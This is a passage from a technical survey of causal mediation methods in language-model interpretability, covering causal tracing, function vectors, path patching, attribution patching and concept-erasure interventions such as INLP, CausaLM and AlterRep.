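Hase and colleagues argue that tracing identifies which states carry a fact during a run, whereas editing requires knowing where a change would best alter the answer. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Many layers add to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer may override what the others contribute. The methods also use different values, since the NIE takes a component's value from the clean prompt, while ROME searches for one that produces the desired answer. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. Tracing did help them choose the token position, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject than at other tokens.

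A successful edit is also weak evidence that a component normally produces the behaviour. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Wang and Veitch used probes to select the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, and the same kind of edit to 16 random heads usually did not. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, the random heads often did as well as the selected ones. Both came close to the result of training with no restriction on which heads could change. Of 24 heads drawn at random and edited alone, 5 matched that unrestricted result.

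Wang and Veitch chose the heads with probes, so their experiment does not test whether indirect effects are a good way to choose them. But it does mean that researchers can't confirm a location just by training a successful edit there. Mueller and colleagues recommend searching over layers, heads and neurons when researchers want to know where a behaviour arises but not how it works. They suggest the results can also help with editing, but cite Hase and colleagues as a caution.

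### Arithmetic in the late layers

Indirect effects can also test a hypothesis about what a component contains. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave GPT-J pairs of questions such as "How much is 11 plus 17?" that differed only in their numbers. They ran the question with answer r' and replaced one MLP or attention output with its value from the question with answer r. Writing P for probabilities before the replacement and P* for those after it, their score is

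IE = ½ [ (P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r') − P*(r')) / P*(r') ]

If the replacement doubles the probability of r and halves that of r', the score is ½(1 + 1) = 1.

The effects were large in the first-layer MLPs at the two numbers, in attention at the last token in layers 11–18, and in the MLPs at the last token around layer 20. Stolfo and colleagues proposed that attention carries the numbers to the last token, where the late MLPs compute the result.

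To check this, they used pairs with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. With these pairs, a component should still have an effect if it holds the numbers, but not if it holds only the result. The share of the total MLP effect due to the late MLPs at the last token fell from 40.2% to 4.4%. In three other models, it fell from 33.5–43.2% to 5.8–7.5%.

The formula may exaggerate this drop. When r and r' are the same number, it reduces to ½(x + 1/x) − 1, where x = P*/P. For small changes, the score grows with the square of the change, so a component that changes the probability half as much gets only about a quarter of the score. However, Stolfo and colleagues report consistent results with differences in log probability, which avoid the squaring.

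Stolfo and colleagues' comparisons with other tasks don't depend on matching the results. The late MLPs accounted for 8.7% of the effect when GPT-J retrieved a number stated in the prompt, and 4.2% when it recalled a fact. For facts, the largest effects were in early layers at the subject, much as Meng and colleagues had found. Stolfo and colleagues also ranked the 4,096 neurons in the MLP output of layer 19. Half of the top 400 for sums written in digits were also in the top 400 for sums written in words. The overlap with factual recall was 9% to 10%, about the level expected by chance.

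### Function vectors

A language model can infer a task from examples in its prompt. Given several words paired with their opposites, it will supply the opposite of a new word. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used indirect effects to find the heads that carry information about the task:

1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples, and average each head's output at the last token separately for each task.
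2. Run it on prompts whose example answers are shuffled, so that they no longer show the task. Record the probability of the correct answer.
3. Repeat step 2 with one head's output replaced by its average for the task. The rise in probability is that head's indirect effect.
4. Average over prompts and tasks, and select the heads with the highest scores. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues took the top 10 of 448.
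5. For each task, add up the selected heads' average outputs. The sum is the task's function vector.

They then added the function vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, at the last token of a new prompt. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions that the model could answer when given ten correct examples.

| Model | Vector added | Shuffled examples | No examples |
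|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J | Average hidden state of one layer | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J | Function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | Function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J produced the opposite of x in 0.3% of cases without the vector and 67.7% with it.

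This test is harder to pass than one that uses trained edits like those of Wang and Veitch. Todd and colleagues built the function vector from the heads' outputs on correct examples, rather than optimising it to produce the right answers, and it worked in prompts unlike the ones used to select the heads. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) uses the same procedure to select heads in a model that processes both images and text.

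### Heads for abstract symbols

More recent work uses the same kind of score to study abstract rules. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B sequences of arbitrary words that followed the pattern ABA or ABB. Given two examples, the model completed 95% of new sequences correctly.

A simplified version with one example shows how they separated the rule from the words. The prompt "cat dog cat, sun pen" follows ABA, so the next word should be "sun". The prompt "dog cat cat, pen sun" follows ABB, so the next word should also be "sun". If a head carries the rule, moving its output from the second prompt to the first should make the model apply ABB to "sun pen" and answer "pen". The score is the change in the logit difference between "pen" and "sun".

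Yang and colleagues used this comparison, and a second in which the words changed but the rule stayed the same, to identify three groups of heads. Heads in early layers mark each word as an A or a B, heads in middle layers predict which of the two comes next, and heads in later layers retrieve the matching word. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any group quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, whereas removing low-scoring heads from the same layers did so only when almost all the heads were gone. The middle group's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the indirect effects that Todd and colleagues use to select heads, so the two methods appear to identify largely the same heads.

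*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) followed these heads in three smaller models as the number of examples grew. On the ABA rule, Gemma 2-2B was right 17% of the time with one example. Replacing the outputs of all three groups of heads with their values from ten-example prompts raised this to 88%. With no examples, adding a function vector raised accuracy from 1% to 86%, but only to 13% when Wessel also switched off the retrieval heads. The function vector therefore seems to supply the rule, while the model still needs the later heads to apply it. However, Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25, which made it far larger than the sum of the heads' normal outputs.

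Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model has such a mechanism. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers from scratch on a similar task and found three heads of the early type. When each model first reached 95% accuracy, they tested it by swapping the internal representation of A for that of B. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the swap changed the answer as predicted in 5% of cases for models trained on two rules and in 95% for models trained on ten.

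### Factual recall from speech

*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin et al., 2026) applied causal tracing to SpiritLM, which adds speech to a Llama 2 text model. With written prompts, the effects were in nearly the same places as in the original model. With spoken versions of the prompts, they were much smaller and more spread out, though some effect remained around the subject. Modica and colleagues infer that the mechanism for recalling facts carries over only partially to speech.

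Other explanations are possible. The comparison uses raw indirect effects rather than shares of the total effect for each kind of input. If noise lowers the probability of the right answer less for speech than for text, every indirect effect for speech could be smaller even if the mechanism is the same. A spoken subject may also cover more tokens than a written one, so restoring a single state would recover less of the subject.

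### What remained of mediation analysis

These studies all change a component's value while leaving the input at its baseline. They differ in the baseline, the new value and the outcome.

| Study | Baseline prompt | Where the new value comes from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Original sentence | Sentence with one word changed | Ratio of two probabilities |
| Meng and colleagues | Prompt with noise on the subject | Same prompt without noise | Probability of the right answer |
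| Stolfo and colleagues | One arithmetic question | Question with other numbers | Relative changes in two probabilities |
| Todd and colleagues | Shuffled examples | Average over prompts with correct examples | Probability of the right answer |
| Yang and colleagues | Sequence following one rule | Sequence following the other rule | Logit difference |

The natural direct effect (NDE) has mostly fallen out of use. Meng and colleagues left it out because they found it "noisy and uninformative". It often adds little to a ranking of small components. If the total effect is 18.6 points and a head has an NIE of 0.1 with no interaction, its NDE is 18.5, and most other heads will have almost the same NDE. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers rarely use the direct effect, but consider it helpful alongside the indirect one. Some papers still define it, including *Images Speak Louder than Words*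 (2024), which studies gender bias in a model that combines images and text.

Without the NDE, researchers can't check how the effects add up. In causal tracing, the state with the largest average indirect effect accounts for 8.7 of the 18.6 points. The other 9.9 are the NDE plus the interaction. Causal tracing can't separate these two because it leaves out the patched run on the clean prompt.

Expressing some of the newer scores as a share of the total effect makes little sense. In the "sun" and "pen" example, both unmodified prompts lead to "sun", so the total effect on the logit difference can be close to zero even when a head's indirect effect is large. The score indicates whether the head carries the rule, rather than how much of the difference between the two outputs passes through the head.

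The term "indirect effect" has also broadened. Todd and colleagues insert an average instead of the value from one matching prompt, and Mueller and colleagues' general definition also covers ablation with zeros.

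## How are effects along single paths, and effects of very many components, computed?

A component's natural indirect effect (NIE) covers every path from that component to the output, and measuring it takes a separate run of the network for each component. Path patching measures only the effect along chosen paths. Attribution patching is faster because it estimates the effects of all components at once.

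### Effects along a chosen route

When an experimenter sets a variable, everything that depends on it receives the new value. To isolate a single path, Pearl instead intervenes on the arrows of the causal graph. Arrows on the chosen path carry the values that result from the treatment, and all other arrows carry baseline values. The path-specific effect is the outcome under this arrangement minus the baseline outcome, Y(a').

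Suppose the input A affects Z and W, Z affects W and Y, and W affects Y. The effect along the route A → Z → W → Y is

Y(Z(a'), W(a', Z(a))) − Y(a')

To isolate the route, we let W respond to Z's treated value while Y responds directly to Z's baseline value; using the same value for both would not isolate it. The natural direct effect (NDE) and the natural indirect effect (NIE) are special cases in which the chosen routes are, respectively, those that avoid the mediator and those that pass through it.

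### The recanting witness

With people, an effect of this kind can be impossible to estimate. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, give the example of AZT, an AIDS drug with side effects that patients treat with other drugs:

- AZT → survival
- AZT → pneumonia → survival
- AZT → pneumonia → antibiotics → survival
- AZT → headache → painkillers → survival

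Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Pneumonia must then take the value it would have with AZT on its direct arrow to survival, but the value it would have without AZT on the route through antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. A variable is a recanting witness if a chosen route leads from the treatment to it, and both a chosen route and an excluded route lead from it to the outcome.

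They prove that if a recanting witness exists, no set of ordinary experiments can determine the average path-specific effect. A simplified version of their proof uses two populations, each with three equally common types of patient. The table shows whether each type gets pneumonia.

| Type | Population 1, without AZT | Population 1, with AZT | Population 2, without AZT | Population 2, with AZT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
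| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | No |

In two hypothetical populations, everyone with pneumonia takes antibiotics, pneumonia is always fatal without them and never with them, and nothing else affects survival. In the first population, no patient would get pneumonia both with and without AZT, while in the second, everyone who would get it without AZT would also get it with AZT. A trial in either population finds pneumonia in one third of patients without AZT and two thirds with it, and no deaths. But if patients on AZT took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it, two thirds of the first population would die and one third of the second. This death rate depends on how many patients would get pneumonia with AZT but not without it, which no trial can observe.

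The corresponding question about painkillers can be answered because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) explains that, for ordinary direct and indirect effects, the problem arises when the treatment affects a variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome.

Transformers contain many such variables. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream carries the output of earlier components around every later one, so every mediator has a bypass. But an experimenter can run the network on both prompts, record the witness's value in each run, and use a different value on each path. Path-specific effects that nobody could estimate from a trial therefore take only a few extra runs to compute.

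### Path patching, run by run

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object. They compared each sentence with a version in which three unrelated names replaced "Mary", "John" and "John".

The method measures how much one attention head (the sender) affects the output through a chosen receiver, such as a later head or the final residual stream:

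1. Run the network on the altered sentence and store the sender's output.
2. Run it on the original sentence and store every head's output.
3. Run the original sentence again with the sender set to its altered value and all other heads fixed at their original values. Let the MLPs recompute, and record what arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the original sentence once more with the recorded input at the receiver. Let everything after the receiver recompute, and compare the logit difference with step 2.

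If the original sentence is the baseline and the altered one is the treatment, the change is a path-specific effect in Pearl's sense. It covers the routes from the sender to the receiver that don't pass through another head.

When the receiver is the final residual stream, path patching gives the head's direct effect on the output. This differs from the NDE, which covers routes that avoid the head. Ordinary patching of the same head also includes its effect through later heads. If ordinary patching lowered the logit difference by 1.0 and path patching to the final stream lowered it by 0.2, the remaining 0.8 would depend on later heads.

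### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. But *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, and the correct name had an average probability of 49%, so another word may often have ranked first.

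The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the output. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) had the largest positive direct effects. These heads attend to "Mary" from the last word and copy it, so the researchers called them name movers.

The next step was to find what directs the name movers' attention. A head computes a query at the position receiving information, and a key and a value at each position it can read from. The match between query and key determines the attention weight, and the value determines what the head copies. Path patching with the name movers' queries as the receiver identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. Repeating the search from these heads led back to the earliest layers.

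| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last word, use the signal to turn the name movers away from "John" |
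| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Compensate if researchers disable the name movers |

The S-inhibition heads mostly transmit the position of the repeated name rather than the name. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with ones that indicated the wrong position but the right name, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" had the higher logit. Outputs with the right position but the wrong name lowered it only to 1.77.

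To test the whole circuit, the researchers replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output on the sentences with unrelated names. The circuit's 26 heads preserved 87% of the logit difference. However, a search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 in logit difference. The circuit can therefore do most of the task, but it does not include everything the model uses. Wang and colleagues also left the MLPs unexplained, although the model could not do the task without those after the first layer.

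The circuit helped predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Adding a sentence that repeats the other name, such as "Mary had a good day", before the final clause raised the share of sentences in which the model rated the subject as more likely than the other name from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, the share was 0.4%.

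### Testing a whole set of routes

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. They copy parts of the causal graph until each route has its own input. A network with two blocks, f0 and f1, computes

f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

With a separate input for each route, this becomes

f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

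Changing x3 alone gives the effect of the route through both blocks. The number of routes doubles with each block, so GPT-2 small, with 24 attention and MLP blocks, has 2^24 (about 17 million) routes, even without counting heads and word positions separately.

The effects of single routes need not add up to the total effect. If f0(x) = x and f1(u) = u², changing the input from 0 to 1 along any one of the four routes raises the output by 1, but changing it along all four raises the output by 6. The extra 2 comes from the two routes that meet inside f1.

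Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test explanations. They kept the original input on the paths that are important according to the explanation and fed another text into the rest. If the explanation is right, the model's predictions should barely change.

They applied this to induction heads, which help a model continue repeated sequences, in a small two-layer model without MLPs. For example, if "Nathan" appeared earlier as the tokens "N" and "athan", these heads help the model predict "athan" after the next "N". In the usual explanation, a first-layer head records at each token which token came before it, and the induction head uses this record to find the token that followed the earlier "N".

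This explanation scored only 28.2% on a scale where 0% means no better than ignoring the induction heads and 100% means reproducing the model's loss on every token. Adding routes that carry a token's identity through other first-layer heads raised the score to 48.6%, and then allowing matches on several preceding tokens raised it to 55.2%. One induction head also seemed to make the model more likely to repeat certain earlier tokens whatever came before them, and including the routes for this raised the score to 73.5%.

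A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but not that they are the only ones involved. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a vote among identical voters, where any majority reproduces the result, so the other voters look irrelevant.

### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Exact patching is impractical for very many components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neurons to test on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per token. Nanda proposed in *Attribution Patching* estimating the effects from gradients instead.

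Let g(m) = Y(a', m) be the outcome when the input stays at the baseline and the mediator is m. Then

NIE = g(M(a)) − g(M(a'))

If the mediator's change is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

g(M(a)) ≈ g(M(a')) + ∇g(M(a')) · (M(a) − M(a'))

and therefore

NIE ≈ ∇g(M(a')) · (M(a) − M(a'))

The estimate is the gradient of the outcome with respect to the mediator, multiplied by the change in the mediator. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give the change for every component. One backward pass on the baseline prompt gives every gradient, using the same computation as training. Taking the gradients on the treatment prompt instead estimates the total indirect effect (TIE).

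In the earlier made-up system, where Y = 1 + 2A + 3M + 4AM, the slope of Y with respect to M is 3 at the baseline and 7 under the treatment. M changes by 1, so the estimates are 3 for the NIE and 7 for the TIE, and both are exact. An interaction between the input and the mediator therefore causes no error by itself. Errors arise when the outcome is a curved function of the mediator.

### How a real effect can get a score of zero

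Suppose Y = min(M, 1), so the outcome stops rising once M reaches 1. If M is 3 at the baseline and 0 under the treatment, the true NIE is 0 − 1 = −1. But the function is flat at M = 3, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero. Swapping the two prompts makes the estimate too large. The gradient at M = 0 is 1 and M rises by 3, so the estimate is 3, while the true effect is 1.

Attention weights can saturate in a similar way. If a head already puts almost all its weight on one word, a tiny change in its query makes almost no difference, but a large change could redirect it to another word. In Kramár and colleagues' experiments, many of the important components that attribution patching ranked too low were queries and keys.

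The improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

AtP\* also deals with cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.00 on the output and an effect of −0.95 through later layers, for a net effect of 0.05. If the approximation overstates the −0.95 by 5%, the estimate is almost exactly zero. AtP\* therefore runs the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Of the three worst misses this corrected among neurons, two had direct effects more than five times their net effects.

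Integrated gradients address the curvature itself by averaging the gradient over all values between M(a') and M(a):

NIE = (M(a) − M(a')) · ∫₀¹ ∇g(M(a') + t(M(a) − M(a'))) dt

This is exact for a single mediator. As M falls from 3 to 0 in the example, the slope is 0 for the first two thirds of the way and 1 for the last third. The average slope is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change in M, −3, gives the correct effect of −1. In practice, researchers average the slope at a few points. Five evenly spaced points (2.7, 2.1, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3) give an average slope of 0.4 and an estimate of −1.2.

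Doing this for one component at a time makes no sense, since a single exact patch takes less compute. Fast versions move many components together, which requires fewer passes, but the answer is no longer guaranteed to be exact.

### Costs and accuracy

The table compares the cost for one pair of prompts, in a network with L layers.

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Exact patching of n components | n + 2 forward passes |
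| Attribution patching | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass |
| Attribution patching with exact attention weights | As above, plus less than 2 forward passes |
| AtP\* | As above, plus L backward passes |
| Integrated gradients, k points, all components together | About k forward and k backward passes |

GPT-2 small has 3,072 MLP neurons in each of its 12 layers, or 36,864 at each word position. Measuring their effects at one position takes 36,866 passes with exact patching and three with attribution patching.

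Kramár and colleagues compared the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how many forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest exact effects, counting the exact patch that confirmed each one. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than all the alternatives, such as patching random groups of components. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. AtP\* found important components that the basic method missed. Its extra backward passes helped less when the researchers averaged effects over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to be specific to one pair.

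These tests concern the ranking of components, not the size of their effects. Kramár and colleagues recommend patching the highest-ranked components exactly, then patching random groups of the rest to put a statistical limit on what the ranking may have missed. They are less confident in gradients for whole layers and suggest ordinary patching there, because larger changes are likely to be less linear.

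### From components to connections

The same idea gives an estimate for each connection between components. If u is an earlier component and v a later one, the estimate is

effect of u → v ≈ (u(a) − u(a')) · ∇Y

where ∇Y is the gradient of the outcome with respect to the input of v on the baseline prompt. Apart from layer normalisation, the change in u's output is also the change it causes in v's input, because u adds its output to the stream that v reads. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately, and two forward passes and one backward pass still cover them all.

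In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy used these estimates to delete the least important connections and kept the rest as a circuit. They report better results than all earlier automated methods, which relied on exact patching. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Hanna and colleagues later added integrated gradients, which made the circuits more faithful to the model's behaviour. Attribution methods were also among the best for finding circuits in the 2025 tests on the MIB benchmark.

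Exact patching remains the standard for studying the effects themselves. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used it in 2026 to compare attention heads in GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, so that approximation errors would not affect their study of interactions.

### Circuits made of features

Gradients also make it practical to test the features of sparse autoencoders, which can far outnumber neurons. Suppose an autoencoder splits an internal vector x into

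x = f1d1 + f2d2 + … + error

with strengths f and directions d. The estimated NIE of feature i is then

(fi(a) − fi(a')) × (di · ∇Y)

where ∇Y is the gradient of the outcome with respect to x. Most features have a strength of zero under both prompts, so their effect is exactly zero. Kramár and colleagues note that with very sparse autoencoders, this may leave few enough active features to patch exactly.

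Marks and colleagues (2024) used indirect effects to select features and the connections between them, and called the results sparse feature circuits. Mueller describes the circuit that Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, uses to predict "4" after a text with items numbered 1 to 3. The circuit contains two mechanisms for what had looked like a single skill. One promotes the next item in any ordered series, and the other copies elements of earlier list items.

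The feature for the next item appeared in layer 3 of the circuit with no connections leading into it, so the circuit did not show how the model builds that feature. To find out, Mueller repeated the analysis with the feature's strength as the outcome instead of the model's prediction. The new circuit ran from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. It also suggested that the layer-3 feature responds mainly to numbers rather than to ordered series in general.

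Mueller found this more informative, but warned that tracing every feature this way would make a circuit too large to understand. The new circuit already included features for numbered citations, which may reflect the texts in the sample rather than how the model continues a list.

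## Can the effect of a human concept be estimated by changing representations?

The methods described so far measure how much of an effect passes through a given component of a network. People who use a text classifier often want to know instead how much a concept, such as a person's gender, the topic of a text or the quality of the food in a restaurant review, changes the model's prediction.

The effect of a concept on the output Y is Y(x') − Y(x), where x is a text and x' is the same text with only that concept changed. This is a total effect with the concept as the treatment, and researchers call it a causal concept effect. In "The nurse said that", swapping one word produces x'. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) gives a harder example, a news commentary on a speech by Donald Trump. Testing whether a sentiment classifier responds to the politician or to adjectives such as "petty"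 and "masterful" would require the same article about someone else. But another politician would have given a different speech, and the writer would have chosen different topics and adjectives.

Comparing existing articles about two politicians doesn't help much, because if commentators use harsher adjectives for one of them, the comparison mixes the effect of the politician with that of the adjectives. Several groups have therefore changed the model's internal vectors instead of the text, aiming for the values the model would have computed for x'. The result is called a counterfactual representation.

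### Erasing a concept by projection

Amnesic probing, the method that Elazar and colleagues used to delete phrase boundaries and parts of speech from BERT, erases a concept by iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the vectors.
2. Remove the direction that the classifier relies on. If w is that direction, with length 1, each vector h becomes h − (w · h)w.
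3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat, until no classifier beats the most common answer by more than one percentage point.

INLP removes several directions per round when a concept has many values. From BERT's 768-coordinate vectors, it removed 36 directions for the starts of phrases, 264 for 12 broad parts of speech and 738 for 41 grammatical relations between words. Erasing the grammatical relations cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions cut it to 12.3%, so most of the drop is not evidence about grammatical relations.

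To test whether INLP had removed more than the intended property, Elazar and colleagues gave the property back to the model as an extra input and retrained the final prediction step. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations.

INLP can also leave information about a concept in the representation, because it only stops linear classifiers from detecting it. When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could still predict them, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. Presumably the later layers rebuilt the property from nonlinear traces or from features that correlate with it. If predictions stay the same after an erasure, the model may not use the concept, or it may be using the information that remains.

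Correlated features cause a deeper problem. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a toy language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, so number can be predicted from the verb. Perfect erasure is then the wrong goal, because making number unpredictable from a vector also requires erasing the verb's identity.

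Guerner and colleagues instead split each vector into a concept part and a remainder, and measure the information in each as if the two parts varied independently. By this measure, a single direction contained much of GPT-style models' information about verb number, while the rest of the vector stayed relatively intact. They found the direction with LEACE, a newer linear method that computes its projection from a formula instead of training classifiers repeatedly. Changing the value along such a direction controlled the number of the generated verb, but this failed for grammatical gender in French.

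### CausaLM: forgetting one concept and keeping another

Feder and colleagues deal with correlated concepts by naming them in advance. Researchers draw a causal graph of the concepts that shape the text, then pick a treated concept, whose effect they want to estimate, and one or more control concepts that might be confused with it. In the Trump example, the adjectives could be the treated concept and the politician the control.

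The next step is to train a copy of BERT further, so that it forgets the treated concept and retains the control. The training minimises

L = L(words) + L(next sentence) + L(control) − λ L(treated)

The first two terms cover BERT's original tasks, predicting hidden words and judging whether one passage follows another. The third trains BERT to produce vectors from which a small classifier can predict the control concept. The last has a minus sign, so BERT is trained to make a classifier for the treated concept fail, even as that classifier is trained to predict the concept. The number λ sets how strongly BERT is trained to forget the treated concept.

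Feder and colleagues then train one task classifier on the original vectors and another on the altered ones. For n texts, the estimated effect is

(1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ |pₖ(xᵢ) − p*ₖ(xᵢ)|

where pₖ and p*ₖ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to class k. If they are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) for some text, that text contributes 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

To compare the estimates with true effects, the researchers needed concepts they could change in the text itself. They deleted the adjectives from product and film reviews, turning "It's a lovely table" into "It's a table". They also generated 33,738 sentences from templates about people's moods and swapped names and pronouns to change the person's gender or race. Each dataset had versions with weaker and stronger correlations between the concept and the label, and the table gives results for the weakest and strongest. "Simple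 comparison" is the difference in average predictions between texts with and without the concept.

| Concept | Correlation with label | True effect | CausaLM | Simple comparison | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Weak | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.01 | not tested |
| Adjectives | Strong | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | not tested |
| Gender | Weak | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Strong | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
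| Race | Weak | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.08 | 0.591 |
| Race | Strong | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.19 | 0.650 |

CausaLM was never off by more than 0.039, while INLP greatly overestimated every effect, possibly because it doesn't protect the control concepts. But CausaLM's errors are large relative to the smallest effects. For example, its estimate for race in the weakly correlated data is three times the true value. The formula adds up absolute differences, so chance differences between the two classifiers raise the estimate and never cancel.

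The agreement for gender is also odd. The true effect compares a sentence about a woman with one about a man, whereas CausaLM compares a sentence with a version that has no gender. If removing gender moved the prediction halfway from one gender's to the other's, CausaLM should report half the true effect, but its estimates were too high. Feder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only remove a concept, not switch its value, and leave switching for future work.

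Nobody could automatically produce counterfactual texts for topics, so they judged those estimates by plausibility. In the strongly correlated data, the estimated effect of a film-related topic was 0.605 on film reviews and 0.267 on kitchen appliance reviews. They also checked that the altered BERT had lost the intended information. A classifier for gender or adjectives did only slightly better than chance on its vectors, while accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 points. This check covers only the concepts the researcher included in the graph.

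### AlterRep: switching a concept on or off

Ravfogel and colleagues extended INLP from deleting a concept to changing its value. Their test case was the boundary of a relative clause. In "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", the masked verb is outside the clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". A model that treated the verb as part of the clause would predict "are", to match "officers". Editing the sentence can't change whether the verb is inside the clause without also changing something else.

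Their method, AlterRep, uses INLP to find eight perpendicular directions w that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. It then splits the vector for the hidden verb into its components along these directions and a remainder, h(rest). If each w has length 1 and points towards "inside", the two counterfactual vectors are

h(inside) = h(rest) + α Σ |w · h| w

h(outside) = h(rest) − α Σ |w · h| w

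With α = 1, each component keeps its size and changes sign only if it is on the wrong side of the boundary. Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 4, which pushes the vector well past the boundary, and reported similar trends for other values. They found the directions using only sentences with past-tense verbs, which mostly have the same form in the singular and plural, so that the directions would not also encode grammatical number.

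In BERT-base, moving the verb "inside" at layer 7 of 12 raised the probability of the wrong form by 14 percentage points. Moving it "outside" lowered this probability, which started at only about 8%, by at most 2 points. In sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the reduction reached 16 points.

The control results were consistent with BERT using clause boundaries. The intervention had no significant effect in sentences without a relative clause, or in those where both nouns had the same number. Random sets of eight directions produced no consistent pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also had an effect on other types, though a weaker one, so BERT seems to represent the boundary partly in a way shared across clause types. Probes could detect the boundary in every layer, but changing its representation had the predicted effect only in layers 5 to 8.

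A positive result like this is easier to interpret than a drop in accuracy after erasure, because the theory predicts which wrong answer the model should give. Ravfogel and colleagues advise more caution with negative results, since a nonlinear network might encode the concept in a way that linear directions don't capture.

### How much an intervention changes besides its target

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes scores for both kinds of failure. Completeness (C) measures how fully an intervention changes the target concept, and selectivity (S) measures how well it preserves other concepts, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability is their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S). An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but almost no completeness, so its reliability is close to zero.

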